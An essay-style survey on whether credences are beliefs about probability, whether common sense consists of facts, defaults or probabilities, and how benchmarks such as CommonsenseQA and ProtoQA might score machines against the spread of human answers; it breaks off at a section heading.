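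Bees are a harder case. Suppose one patch of flowers has nectar nine times in ten and another five times in ten, and the bees always check the better patch first. They act as though they were more confident of finding nectar there, but it is hard to believe that they have thoughts about likelihood. Moon and Jackson suggest that the bees have no credences either. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she believes anything about it, because her nervous system has already responded to the heat. A similar mechanism may guide the bees. This is a reasonable answer for bees, but it doesn't settle the case of the dog. Pavese thought that a dog could be confident of getting a bone but presumably could not have opinions about chances. Moon and Jackson have to either credit the dog with a simple thought about likelihood or deny that it is confident at all.

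Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, raises a related problem for people who have the concept. Sally tells her mother about a quarrel between two friends, in a sentence about what he said that she said that she knows he believes. Her mother can only just follow it. Since Sally usually takes the man's side, her mother is only moderately confident that it is true. Let p be what Sally said. Jackson's argument runs as follows:

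1. The mother can grasp p but nothing more complex than p.
2. She can have a credence in p.
3. "Probably p" is more complex than p.
4. Nobody can believe what they cannot grasp.
5. So she has a credence in p but cannot believe that p is probable.

One could doubt that adding "probably" makes a proposition too complex for someone who can grasp p. Jackson admits that the mother might still grasp "not p", and it isn't obvious why "probably p" should be much harder. She answers that people can also have precise credences in such propositions, and that "it is 0.7 probable that p" is more to take in. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the normal way to report the mother's credence is to say that she thinks p is fairly likely, so Jackson cannot simply assume that the mother has the credence without the belief. Jackson's argument needs only one possible case to succeed. She is unsure whether it also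 threatens Moss's view, because that depends on what a person has to grasp to believe a set of probability spaces.

### The triviality results

Several philosophers' proofs seem to show that if credences are beliefs about probability, a rational person can only have credences of 0 and 1. Mark Schroeder's proof is the easiest to follow. Suppose there is a single proposition Q, "rain is 0.7 probable", which a rational person believes exactly when her credence in rain is 0.7, whatever else she has learned.

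If Q is compatible with rain, someone could be certain of both. Her certainty of Q means she believes it, so her credence in rain must be 0.7. But she is certain of rain, so her credence must also be 1. If Q is incompatible with rain, anyone certain of Q must have a credence of 0 in rain, but believing Q requires a credence of 0.7. Q can avoid both conflicts only by being a contradiction, which no rational person believes. The same argument applies to every other number between 0 and 1.

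Lennertz (2023), in *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes the view, because it shows only that no single proposition can be what everyone with a given credence believes at all times. If a credence of 0.7 in rain is a belief that rain is 0.7 probable *on my present evidence*, the proposition believed differs from person to person, and changes for each person as she learns more. Someone who becomes certain that it is raining no longer believes that rain is 0.7 probable on her evidence, because her evidence has changed.

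Lennertz gives the example of two people with a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads. Fred knows only that the coin was fair. Sally has heard that it landed heads from a witness who she knows tells the truth exactly half the time. They have the same credence, but their beliefs are about different evidence. Beliefs about probability may therefore seem to be always shifting, but beliefs about time are too. A woman who thinks "I am sitting on the couch now" and thinks it again ten minutes later has believed two different things without any effort.

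This answer works, but it brings back the problem of Ana and Ben. Suppose one person says that rain in central Lagos on 30 July 2049 is 87% likely and another denies it. They seem to disagree, and Lennertz has to explain how. He suggests, among other things, that people who discuss such questions assume they share their evidence, or have in mind the evidence they will have by the time they must act. Buchanan and Dogramaci instead reject two assumptions they find in some of the proofs: that what people believe is always a set of possible worlds, and that truth never depends on the assessor. So the conservative view fails in its simplest version, on which "rain is 0.7 probable" states one fixed fact for everyone.

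### Evidence that points one way, but which?

Many philosophers reject the view because of cases in which a person knows that her evidence is decisive but cannot tell what it shows. Lennertz adds a huge prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, to Konek's story about Amy's package. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the number's last digit is 1 or 3. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she has no idea which of these is the last digit of this one, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she also knows how to multiply and subtract, so what she knows already settles the answer. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so the number ends in 1 and the package has arrived.) Amy therefore believes that the evidential probability that it has arrived is either 0 or 1, so her credence of 0.5 can't be a belief that this probability is 0.5.

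Moon and Jackson discuss a similar case in which a trustworthy genie tells Sally that her complicated evidence strongly supports either p or its negation. They reply that Sally's total evidence includes what the genie said and the fact that she can't interpret the rest, and that p is about 0.5 probable given all of this. The same reply seems right for Buchanan and Dogramaci's example of a meteorologist whose data clearly favour or exclude rain, but who has taken a drug that stops her reading them properly.

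It is less convincing for Amy, because the rules of probability give a mathematical truth a probability of 1 on any evidence, so her ignorance can't lower it. A defender could say that evidential probability doesn't follow the rules in such cases. But Buchanan and Dogramaci say credences should obey the rules because beliefs that break them can't all be true. They also hold that an ideally rational thinker's credences match the evidential probabilities, and such a thinker would do the sum.

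Lennertz prefers to say that Amy *accepts* that delivery is 0.5 probable without believing it. Accepting a claim in this sense means relying on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth, as people do when they use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps calculating the tip on a restaurant bill, and her answer alternates between $45 and $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she settles on $50, which she knows is wrong, and divides it among five diners. Similarly, Amy can rely on 0.5 when she decides whether to ask a neighbour to look for the package.

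One could then say that Amy's acceptance is her credence, so that credences are thoughts about probability but not always beliefs. Or one could say that she has no credence of 0.5 and only acts as if she had. Lennertz leans towards the second view, partly because accepting inconsistent claims may do no harm. If Amy accepted both 45% and 55%, for example, she might have reason to call the neighbour on either figure. This makes it harder to explain why her credences should obey the rules of probability if they are acceptances.

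Neither option fits Amy well. People can usually choose what to accept, as Zelda did, but Amy hasn't chosen to be unsure about her package. She would be just as unsure if she had nothing to decide. It is also odd to deny that she is 0.5 confident when she says so, bets accordingly and would be equally surprised by either outcome. But Lennertz plausibly thinks that few people would say Amy *knows* delivery is 50% likely, given that she knows her evidence settles the question. If so, the case is a problem for his account of credences but not for the claim that knowing what is likely means knowing a fact about evidence.

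### Is the debate itself confused?

Schwarz (2026), in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, thinks philosophers should not ask whether credences reduce to beliefs without degrees, or the reverse. Desires vary in strength, and nobody asks how they relate to desires without strength, because there are none. Perhaps there are no beliefs without degrees either, only a word, "belief", that doesn't mention the degree. One can still ask how reports using this word relate to people's credences, but that is a question about the word. Schwarz is right that one can't take beliefs without degrees for granted. But Williamson argued for them using the example of a lottery player who bets on losing but doesn't believe she will lose, and Schwarz's charge that the question is confused holds only if arguments like that fail.

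Schwarz's more specific objection is that even philosophers who think credences *should* match evidential probabilities have never thought that they match by definition. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), he imagines someone who spends a week building an exact duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Friday she switches it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. Arguably, her evidence is now neutral on whether she is the person or the brain in the vat. Schwarz argues that she should stay confident that she is the person, because she has learned nothing she didn't expect. Even if he is wrong about that, we can make sense of her being confident of something she judges to be no more than 0.5 probable on her evidence.

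If her confidence were a belief that the claim is highly probable on her evidence, as Moon and Jackson propose, she would be contradicting herself. Buchanan and Dogramaci can describe her better because they distinguish believing that something is probable from believing that it is probable on one's evidence, and they allow that a person can have one belief without the other. But by their standard of truth, she should judge her own confidence to be mistaken, which Schwarz denies.

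Schwarz offers a repair on which "rain is 0.7 probable" is true or false relative to a probability function, whether or not that function reflects anyone's evidence. Ana then has a credence of 0.7 in rain just when she believes that rain is 0.7 probable. This comes close to Moss's theory, since the functions that make the claim true form a set much like one of Moss's contents. But Schwarz doubts that the repair explains what a credence is, because Ana's belief doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, as ordinary beliefs do. Perhaps we can explain what it is to believe that rain is 0.7 probable only by saying that it is to have a credence of 0.7 in rain.

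The circle that ruled out beliefs about one's own credences would then return. It also threatens one definition of evidential probability, which Moon and Jackson mention without endorsing, as the confidence an ideal thinker would have on the same evidence. They rightly say that a child can think something likely without thinking about ideal thinkers. But a philosopher who used this definition would still be explaining credences in terms of credences. To avoid the circle, one can treat evidential probability as basic, as Buchanan and Dogramaci are willing to do, and hope that it is clear enough without a definition.

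Schwarz also objects that the view fits badly with decision theory, which explains choices by credences and desires alone. If credences are beliefs about probability, all other beliefs seem to play no part in explaining choices. The scale from 0 to 1 is also only a convention for measuring people's confidence, so it is strange to suppose that they have beliefs about the number itself. Moon and Jackson can partly answer this second objection, since on their view people often believe only that one thing is more likely than another.

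### "She knows it will probably rain"

Suppose Ana has seen the dark sky and thinks it will probably rain, while Ben has heard a later forecast that rain is unlikely. All the main views allow that someone can know it will probably rain, but they differ over what that person knows and whether Ben can agree that Ana knows it.

| View of credence | What Ana would know | What makes it correct | Can Ben say that she knows? |
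|---|---|---|---|
| A degree of confidence in a plain proposition, never itself knowledge | A separate fact, such as that her evidence supports rain | That fact | Yes |
| A belief about the believer's own evidence | Her credence is the belief that is knowledge | Her evidence makes rain likely | Yes |
| A belief about probability whose truth depends on the assessor | Her credence is the belief that is knowledge | The assessor's evidence makes rain likely | No |
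| A belief in a probabilistic content, as Moss holds | Her credence is the belief that is knowledge | Rain is likely, with no further fact behind it | No |

Ordinary speech gives evidence for both answers. Ben can contradict Ana by saying "No, it probably won't", which fits the views of Moss and of Buchanan and Dogramaci. But if the day stays dry, Ana can say, "We knew it would probably rain, so we moved the party indoors", and Ben can agree that they did know. This fits the view of Moon and Jackson, and that of philosophers who think credences are never knowledge. Moss could compare Ana's remark to people saying they "knew" Clinton would win in 2016, but Ana doesn't seem to be exaggerating.

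## Is common sense made of facts, rules with exceptions, or probabilities?

Some common sense seems to consist of plain facts that everyone knows. People don't say that the Earth has probably existed for many years, or that they probably have two hands. Rain is a convenient example for the view that people know probabilities, because nobody expects to be certain about the weather.

### Moore's list and Wittgenstein's hinges

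The British philosopher G. E. Moore defended this view in *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) by listing truisms: that he had a body, that it was born at a certain time and had stayed on or near the Earth's surface ever since, that the Earth had existed for many years before that, and that many other people had lived on it. He claimed to know each of these with certainty, and to know that most other people knew the same sort of thing about themselves.

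Some philosophers had replied that such beliefs are only common sense, which people share but do not strictly know. Moore thought this reply contradicts itself. To call a belief common sense is to say that many people hold it, which assumes that many people exist. If the philosopher is certain of that, he knows something he says nobody knows. Moore saw that this argument works only against someone who claims to be certain. A more careful opponent could say it is only very probable that other people exist and share these beliefs. When Moore asked himself whether he might know only that his truisms were highly probable, he admitted that he had "nothing better to say" than that he seemed to know them with certainty. He also admitted that he couldn't say what his evidence for most of them was.

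Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed Moore's list in notes from the last eighteen months or so of his life, which his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He agreed that the truisms were certain but thought Moore was wrong to say he *knew* them. If someone claims to know something, we can usually ask how she knows, and she can give grounds that are surer than the claim. But nothing Ana could say to show that the Earth existed a century ago would be surer than the claim itself. Historians of the last hundred years don't investigate whether the Earth existed then, and their documents would be worthless as evidence if it hadn't. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn.

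Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, says the crucial question is what this "peculiar logical role" amounts to. Readers of the notes still disagree about the answer. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, both think Wittgenstein did not count hinges as knowledge. Moyal-Sharrock goes further and treats them as something like rules of a game, which are neither true nor false. Others doubt that the notes support even the reading that Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard share.

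Hinges make it hard to describe all of common sense with credences. Wittgenstein denied that a mistake merely becomes less probable as we pass from claims about a distant planet to "this is my hand". At some point, he wrote, "it has ceased to be conceivable". That suggests a credence of 1. But if P(A) is 1, then P(A | B) is also 1 for any B with a probability above 0, so a person who conditionalizes can never lose a certainty. Yet hinges do change, as Wittgenstein recognised when he compared them to a river bed that slowly shifts. One of his examples was that nobody had ever been on the moon. He thought the whole of physics forbade people to believe that anyone had. Less than twenty years later, two men walked on the moon. A very high credence seems to describe his attitude to that claim better than certainty does. It is less clear that a very high credence also describes our belief that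 the Earth existed last week, because it is hard to think of anything that would count as evidence against it.

Whichever view is right, Moore's list covers little of what people rely on from day to day. It would not help Ana work out why there is a pan of water on the stove. She needs generalisations about kitchens and people, nearly all of which have exceptions.

### Three ways to treat a penguin

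Computer scientists who tried to write down common sense in the language of logic met this problem early. Their standard example is that birds fly. Suppose we write this as a rule without exceptions, and add that every penguin is a bird and that no penguin flies. These three rules can all be true only if there are no penguins. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, it follows both that he flies, since he is a bird, and that he doesn't, since he is a penguin. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who accepted all four statements could prove any falsehood, even one that has nothing to do with birds.

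We could change the rule to "every bird that is not a penguin flies", and then add exceptions for ostriches, kiwis, chicks and birds with broken wings. But as *Uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* points out, a rule that lists its exceptions stops working when information is incomplete. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that he flies until she has ruled out every exception. The list also has no natural end. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes considered the rule that if you look up the number of someone who is at home and dial it, you will reach them. They noted that the page might be missing from the phone book, somebody might have inked out the number, or the person might suddenly have fallen ill. They gave seven exceptions and said they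 could think of as many more as they wished.

A default rule doesn't need a list of exceptions. In the version that the logician Raymond Reiter published in 1980, if something is a bird, and nothing we know is inconsistent with its flying, we may conclude that it flies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, we infer that Tweety the bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that he is a penguin or a kiwi. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. However, if "penguins don't fly" is also a default, two defaults apply to Tweety the penguin and lead to opposite conclusions. People easily see that the penguin rule should take priority because it is more specific, but a basic default logic needs an extra instruction to give it priority.

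Conditional probabilities need no such instruction. Imagine 1,000 birds, of which 10 are penguins. None of the penguins fly, and 940 of the other birds do. Then:

- P(flies | bird) = 940/1,000 = 0.94
- P(bird | penguin) = 10/10 = 1
- P(flies | penguin) = 0/10 = 0

These can all be true at once. If Ana learns that Tweety is one of these birds, her credence that he flies should be 0.94, and if she then learns that he is a penguin, it should fall to 0. She can keep every general claim she accepted, since 94% of the birds still fly.

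The probabilities alone also don't justify some common-sense inferences. *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl 1996) gives the example of red birds. Anyone who thinks that birds normally fly will assume that red ones do too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 birds are red. The figures above are compatible with all 20 flying or none of them flying, because 50 birds other than penguins don't fly. To infer that red birds normally fly, one needs either another number or an assumption that colour makes no difference.

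### Where would the numbers come from?

McCarthy and Hayes had already raised a similar objection in 1969. They agreed that a system for representing common sense would eventually have to include statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every statement. They didn't see how to assign probabilities to statements with words like "all" or "some" in a way that matched people's degree of conviction. They also argued that the information needed to assign them "is not ordinarily available", so a system that required numerical probabilities couldn't represent what people actually know.

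If we describe birds by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether they are red, injured or caged, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. A complete set of probabilities would need a number for nearly every one. Builders of early expert systems (programs that imitated specialists such as doctors) had trouble even with far shorter lists. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, observed that it was difficult to get experts to commit to particular conditional probabilities, and that changing the numbers barely affected how well the systems worked. Doyle preferred programs that reason from explicit assumptions and can later withdraw them. But a defender of probability could reply that if the exact values hardly matter, rough guesses will do.

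Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, rejected the objection outright. Researchers had by then invented many alternatives for handling uncertainty, including default logic, and he argued that probability was all they needed. He wrote that the difficulties behind these alternatives "exist only in the minds of their inventors". In his view, the inventors had assumed that a probability must be a frequency, obtained by counting. Cheeseman returned to an older conception, on which a probability measures how strongly one should believe something given particular evidence. On that conception, a person with little evidence still has a probability, though it may change a lot when she learns more.

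This explains how there could be a number without a count, but it doesn't show that people have the billion numbers, or that the ones they give when asked are more than guesses. Judea Pearl answered the first part of that objection better, by reducing how many numbers are needed. In a Bayesian network, each feature depends directly on only a few others. Whether a bird flies may depend on its species and on whether it is injured, but not on the day of the week. If each of the 30 features depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 240 numbers (30 × 2³). The network then includes the assumption that colour makes no difference to flight. People still have to know what depends on what, but they often seem surer of that than of any probability.

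### Rules as near-certainties

Pearl also tried to give defaults a meaning in terms of probability without using particular numbers at all. The idea came from the American philosopher Ernest Adams, who had developed a logic for "if" based on conditional probabilities. In Pearl's adaptation, which he set out in the 1988 book chapter *Logic and Probability*, a default is a claim that some conditional probability is extremely close to 1. "Birds fly" becomes

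P(flies | bird) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε (epsilon) can be as small as one likes. A conclusion follows from some defaults if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by bringing theirs close enough to 1.

This explains why the more specific rule wins. Suppose that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Then at most a share ε of penguins fly, and at least a share 1 − ε of them are birds. It follows that

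P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ ε / (1 − ε).

If ε is 0.01, the probability that an animal flies, given that it is a penguin and a bird, is at most about 0.0101. The calculation doesn't use the general rule that birds fly, so that rule can't change this bound.

On its own, this method is very cautious and still says nothing about red birds. Goldszmidt and Pearl therefore add the assumption that every situation is as normal as the defaults allow. They give each possibility a rank, a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. A rank of 1 corresponds to a probability of roughly the size of ε, a rank of 2 to roughly ε², and so on. For the rules about birds and penguins, the ranks are as follows:

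| Possibility | Default it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A bird, not a penguin, that flies | None | 0 |
| A bird, not a penguin, that doesn't fly | Birds fly | 1 |
| A penguin that doesn't fly | Birds fly | 1 |
| A penguin that flies | Penguins don't fly | 2 |

We believe whatever is true in all the least surprising possibilities that fit the facts. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the least surprising possibilities have rank 0, and he flies in all of them, so we believe he flies. If we also know he is a penguin, the least surprising possibilities have rank 1, and he doesn't fly in any of them, so we believe he doesn't fly. We believe a red bird flies because no rule mentions colour, so red birds are no more surprising than other birds.

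The method has some odd results. If we add the default that birds have wings, it doesn't settle whether penguins have them. A possibility's rank depends only on the most serious default it breaks, and a flightless penguin already breaks "birds fly", so being wingless too makes it no more surprising. Goldszmidt and Pearl can get the right answer by making some defaults firmer than others, but they admit that this isn't entirely satisfactory. Ranks also prevent small risks from adding up, so the method gives wrong answers about lotteries. They think this is an acceptable tradeoff for being able to combine beliefs freely, since everyday chains of reasoning are usually short.

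Still, this is a good answer to McCarthy and Hayes, because it shows that one can reason with the structure of probability theory while knowing only which things are normal and which are surprising. It also makes the dispute between defaults and probabilities look less deep than Cheeseman's attack suggested. But the interpretation assumes that a person who accepts "birds fly" thinks nearly all birds fly, and people accept many sentences of this form without thinking they hold in nearly all cases.

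### Mosquitoes and paperbacks

Generics are sentences, such as "birds fly", that generalise about a kind without using a word like "all" or "most" to say how many of its members they cover. Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition* (2008), discusses some that fit badly with any simple rule about numbers. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. They reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% of books are. They accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", though only female ducks lay eggs.

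Leslie argues that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which develops before children can handle words like "all" and "most" and doesn't depend on quantities alone. When people expect a kind to have a certain type of feature, such as a way of reproducing for an animal, a fair number of examples is enough to support the generic, which is why we accept "ducks lay eggs". When a feature is striking, usually because it is dangerous, very few examples are enough, provided the other members of the kind are disposed to have it too, as any mosquito could pick up the virus. Features that are neither expected nor striking must belong to nearly all members of the kind.

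The kind of exception also matters. A drake doesn't lay eggs, but he has no competing way of producing young. A hardback is harder to ignore as an exception because it has a definite feature of its own.

If Leslie is right, a person can accept a generic without a high credence that any given individual fits it. Someone who accepts that mosquitoes carry the virus shouldn't be confident that the one on her arm does. Generics can therefore be a poor guide to what is likely. Leslie has argued that this way of thinking contributes to prejudice, because people can generalise from violent acts by a few members of a group to the whole group.

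The psychologists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman offered a probabilistic account in *The Language of Generalization* (2019). Let x be the share of a kind that has some feature. On their account, a generic says that x is above a threshold, but the listener doesn't know what the threshold is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that x exceeds the threshold is then x itself. So if P(x) is how probable the listener thought each share was beforehand, judging by other kinds of thing, her new probability is

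P(x | generic) = P(x) × x / m,

where m is the average share she expected. Hearing the generic makes the true share more probable to her if that share is above m. The speaker then has a reason to use the generic.

We can apply this to the examples with some invented numbers. Most kinds of animal never carry West Nile virus, so m might be 0.0005. If 1% of mosquitoes carry it, x/m is 20, and the generic is very informative. About half of the members of nearly every kind of animal are female, so x/m for "ducks are female" is about 1, and the listener learns nothing from the sentence. Many kinds of animal don't lay eggs, so m for egg-laying might be 0.25. If half of all ducks lay eggs, x/m for "ducks lay eggs" is 2. Tessler and Goodman tested the model on familiar generics about animals and found that it predicted which ones people accept much better than the share of each kind with the property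 did alone.

The account has more trouble with the paperbacks. If the listener compares books with chairs and bicycles, none of which are paperbacks, m is tiny and the formula wrongly makes "books are paperbacks" a very good thing to say. If she compares them with narrower kinds, such as novels and cookbooks, m is close to 0.8 and the formula correctly makes the sentence uninformative. So the account needs a way to determine which comparison people make, and Leslie's point about hardbacks may be part of the answer. The account does show that common sense can involve probabilities without the simple rule that "Ks are F" means most Ks are F.

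A similar problem affects Adams's idea that "if A, then B" is acceptable when B is highly probable given A. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable*, give the example "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV very probably works whether or not Mark is wearing socks, yet the sentence sounds wrong. They draw on an experiment by Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues, who wrote 144 conditionals about 12 everyday situations. People generally found a conditional more acceptable when its first part supported its second than when the two were unrelated or in conflict. Everyday rules seem to include information about what makes a difference to what, which a single conditional probability leaves out.

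### Do people reason with probabilities?

How people's minds work is a separate question from how best to represent common sense. Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille argued for a probabilistic approach to the mind in *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2006). They pointed out that people constantly have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, as when they recognise an object in poor light or learn a word from a few examples, and that probability theory describes how to do this well. Earlier probabilistic models were too simple for much of human thought, but newer ones could include grammars, causes and relations between things. Such models mainly describe the problem the mind solves and what a good solution looks like, and they can leave open how the brain finds it.

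The best-known evidence against the approach comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the rules of probability the second can't be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

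Part of the explanation may be that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or that they didn't take "probable" in the mathematical sense. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked people which of the two they would rather bet on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the mistake more. In a question about a health survey, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of a sample of 100 were in each group, only 25% made the mistake.

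Some defenders of the probabilistic approach think that such errors come from the way the mind estimates probabilities. Adam Sanborn and Chater argued in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) that the brain doesn't calculate with probabilities at all. It calls to mind a few examples and works with those, as a pollster estimates a vote by asking a few people. With endless samples the results would obey the rules of probability, but people take only a few. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater added in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that people sensibly allow for having so few by moving their estimates towards the middle. If S of N examples fit a description, the estimate is

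(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β sets how strong the adjustment is. They also assume that people draw fewer examples for a complicated description than for a simple one.

Suppose β is 1 and, given what we know about Linda, the true probability that she is a bank teller is 0.05 and the true probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04. With 10 examples for "bank teller", the average estimate is (0.5 + 1)/12, or 0.125. With 8 for "feminist bank teller", the average estimate is higher, at (0.32 + 1)/10, or 0.132. If the added detail were very unlikely, so that the probability of both was 0.002, the average estimate for both would be about 0.102, and the fallacy would be less common.

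This explanation is attractive because a procedure that approximates the rules of probability also predicts when people will break them. But on these figures, people would make the mistake only about 69% of the time, not the 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found. One could adjust the figures to close the gap, or add that the description of Linda brings feminists to mind, so that the samples are biased as well as small. That addition brings the account close to Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, that people judge how well Linda resembles each description.

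### Models built for the occasion

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that when a question comes up, people pick out what seems relevant, build a small probabilistic model from it and reason within that, rather than consulting one huge model of everything they know. Earlier probabilistic models had only the variables that a researcher gave them. A model of a tug-of-war could account for strength and effort but not for the news that one of the players had eaten a bad oyster, which people easily take into account.

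In their computer version of this idea, a language model does the picking out. Given a story and some questions, it translates them into a formal notation and writes down relevant background knowledge, for example that rowing speed varies widely among athletes but stronger athletes tend to row faster. It then lists which things depend on which and turns the result into a small probabilistic program. Standard inference methods run the program to get the answers. At several stages, the system produces multiple candidates and keeps the best one.

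Wong and colleagues compared the system's judgments with those of people who read the same stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon. They answered questions such as how strong an athlete was or who would win the next match. The stories gave full background information in one experiment and much less in another. In a third, they included new details that other participants had suggested might change their predictions. In all three, the system's answers were closer to people's than those of the same language model alone, whether or not it reasoned step by step first.

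If people do something similar, the three answers about common sense don't really conflict. The background sentences in this system are rules with exceptions, and they become probabilities only when a question requires it. The system can also include hinges. A model of a canoe race has no variable for whether the Earth existed last week, so people who use the model assign that no probability, and it stays fixed because it was left out. A person can include it in her next model if she has a reason to. This may describe the moon landing better than saying that a certainty somehow dropped below 1.

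But the experiments show only that such a system predicts people's judgements well, which is weak evidence about how the mind produces them. The laws of motion predict where a high ball will land. A fielder can get there by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate, without knowing those laws or calculating the ball's path. In the same way, people's judgements may fit a probability model although their minds store no probabilities. Sanborn and Chater think this is the case.

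Whether any of these credences are knowledge is a separate question. Storing a precise probability doesn't make it knowledge, since a person could have got it from a horoscope. A credence also doesn't need to be stored to be knowledge. Most people know that 4,317 is more than 12 without ever having thought about it, because they can work it out at once from other things they know. If credences can be knowledge, Ana may likewise know that a bird called Tweety can probably fly, though she never considered him until someone asked. Whether she does depends partly on what she puts into her model. If she is standing outside the penguin house at a zoo and doesn't take that into account, she doesn't know that Tweety can probably fly, even if her credence of 0.94 follows perfectly from her model.

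## How can a test score a machine on probabilities instead of single right answers?

Even if common sense is partly a matter of probabilities, most tests of it in machines have been multiple choice. One answer to each question, called the gold label, counts as correct, and a machine's score is the percentage of questions where it picks that answer.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built a well-known test of this kind, *CommonsenseQA*. They used ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them, to find sets of concepts that all have the same relation to one other concept. For instance, a kettle, a bath and a river are all places where one might find water. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, then wrote questions that mentioned the shared concept and fitted only one member of the set. Because the options are so similar, choosing the word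 most closely associated with the question isn't enough. In 2018 the best model answered 56% of the questions correctly, and people answered 89% correctly.

A gold label makes sense when only one answer is reasonable, but many everyday questions have several. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives an example from the American game show *Family Feud*, whose producers put each question to 100 people. For one question, 49 answered "magazines" and 43 answered "newspapers". If "magazines" were the gold label, a machine that answered "newspapers" would score zero, the same as one that gave an unrelated answer such as "soup".

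The label also hides differences between machines that agree on the top answer. Imagine asking 100 people, and then two machines many times over, why somebody is boiling water:

| Purpose | People | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Killing germs | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Both machines favour tea, so both get full marks if tea is counted as the single right answer. But machine B's answers are spread much as people's are, while machine A hardly ever gives germs as an answer.

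Asking machines for probabilities doesn't solve this problem if the test still has only one right answer. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports calibration errors and Brier scores, as well as the percentage of correct answers, on CommonsenseQA and two similar tests. In its usual form for several options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the machine's probabilities and the target values, which are 1 for the gold label and 0 for every other option. Lower scores are better. With tea as the gold label, machine A scores 0.017 and machine B scores 0.465, so machine A looks far better even though it gives little probability to half of people's answers. If we instead count each person's answer as correct in turn and take the average, machine A scores 0.86 and machine B scores 0.63. The order reverses because the gold label leaves out the other half of people's answers, not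 because of a fault in the Brier score.

Some evidence from another field suggests that this matters in practice. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on classifying social media content. The larger models tended to do best where people agreed on the label, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. A test that kept only the agreed cases would have missed this.

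### Giving credit for several answers

The simplest remedy is to accept more than one answer. *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) took questions from tests that supplied one answer each and asked crowd workers for more. Three workers reviewed the candidate answers to each question, and an answer was accepted if at least two of them chose it. This stops a machine from losing marks for a sensible answer that the original test didn't list, but it doesn't distinguish an answer that nearly everyone would give from one that few people would think of.

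Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) built *ProtoQA*, a test that gives more credit for more popular answers, as the game show *Family Feud* does. They collected 9,762 questions from the show's fan websites for training models. For testing, they wrote 154 new questions and got 100 answers to each from crowd workers in the United States. Two experts then grouped the answers to each question by meaning. For a question about what people usually do before they leave the house for work, 43 answers involved showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast.

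A machine gives a ranked list of answers. Each answer that matches a group adds that group's size to the machine's points, but each group counts only once. The final score is the machine's total as a percentage of the most points possible with that number of answers. "Shower, breakfast" gets 73 out of 73 points, or 100%, and so does "breakfast, shower", since it matches the same groups. Order matters only if the list is cut short. With one answer allowed, the second list would get 30 out of 43 points for "breakfast", or about 70%.

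People did much better than the models of the day. With a single answer, another group of people earned 78% of the maximum, while the language model GPT-2 earned 6%, or 36% after training on the game-show questions. With ten answers, people earned 77%, while GPT-2 earned 31% without that training and 54% with it.

Boratko and colleagues kept only the test questions for which the eight largest groups held at least 85 of the 100 answers. This made the scoring more reliable, but it also removed the questions on which people's common sense varied most. Machines A and B would still get the same score, because both would list tea, cooking and germs in that order.

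### Comparing the whole spread of answers

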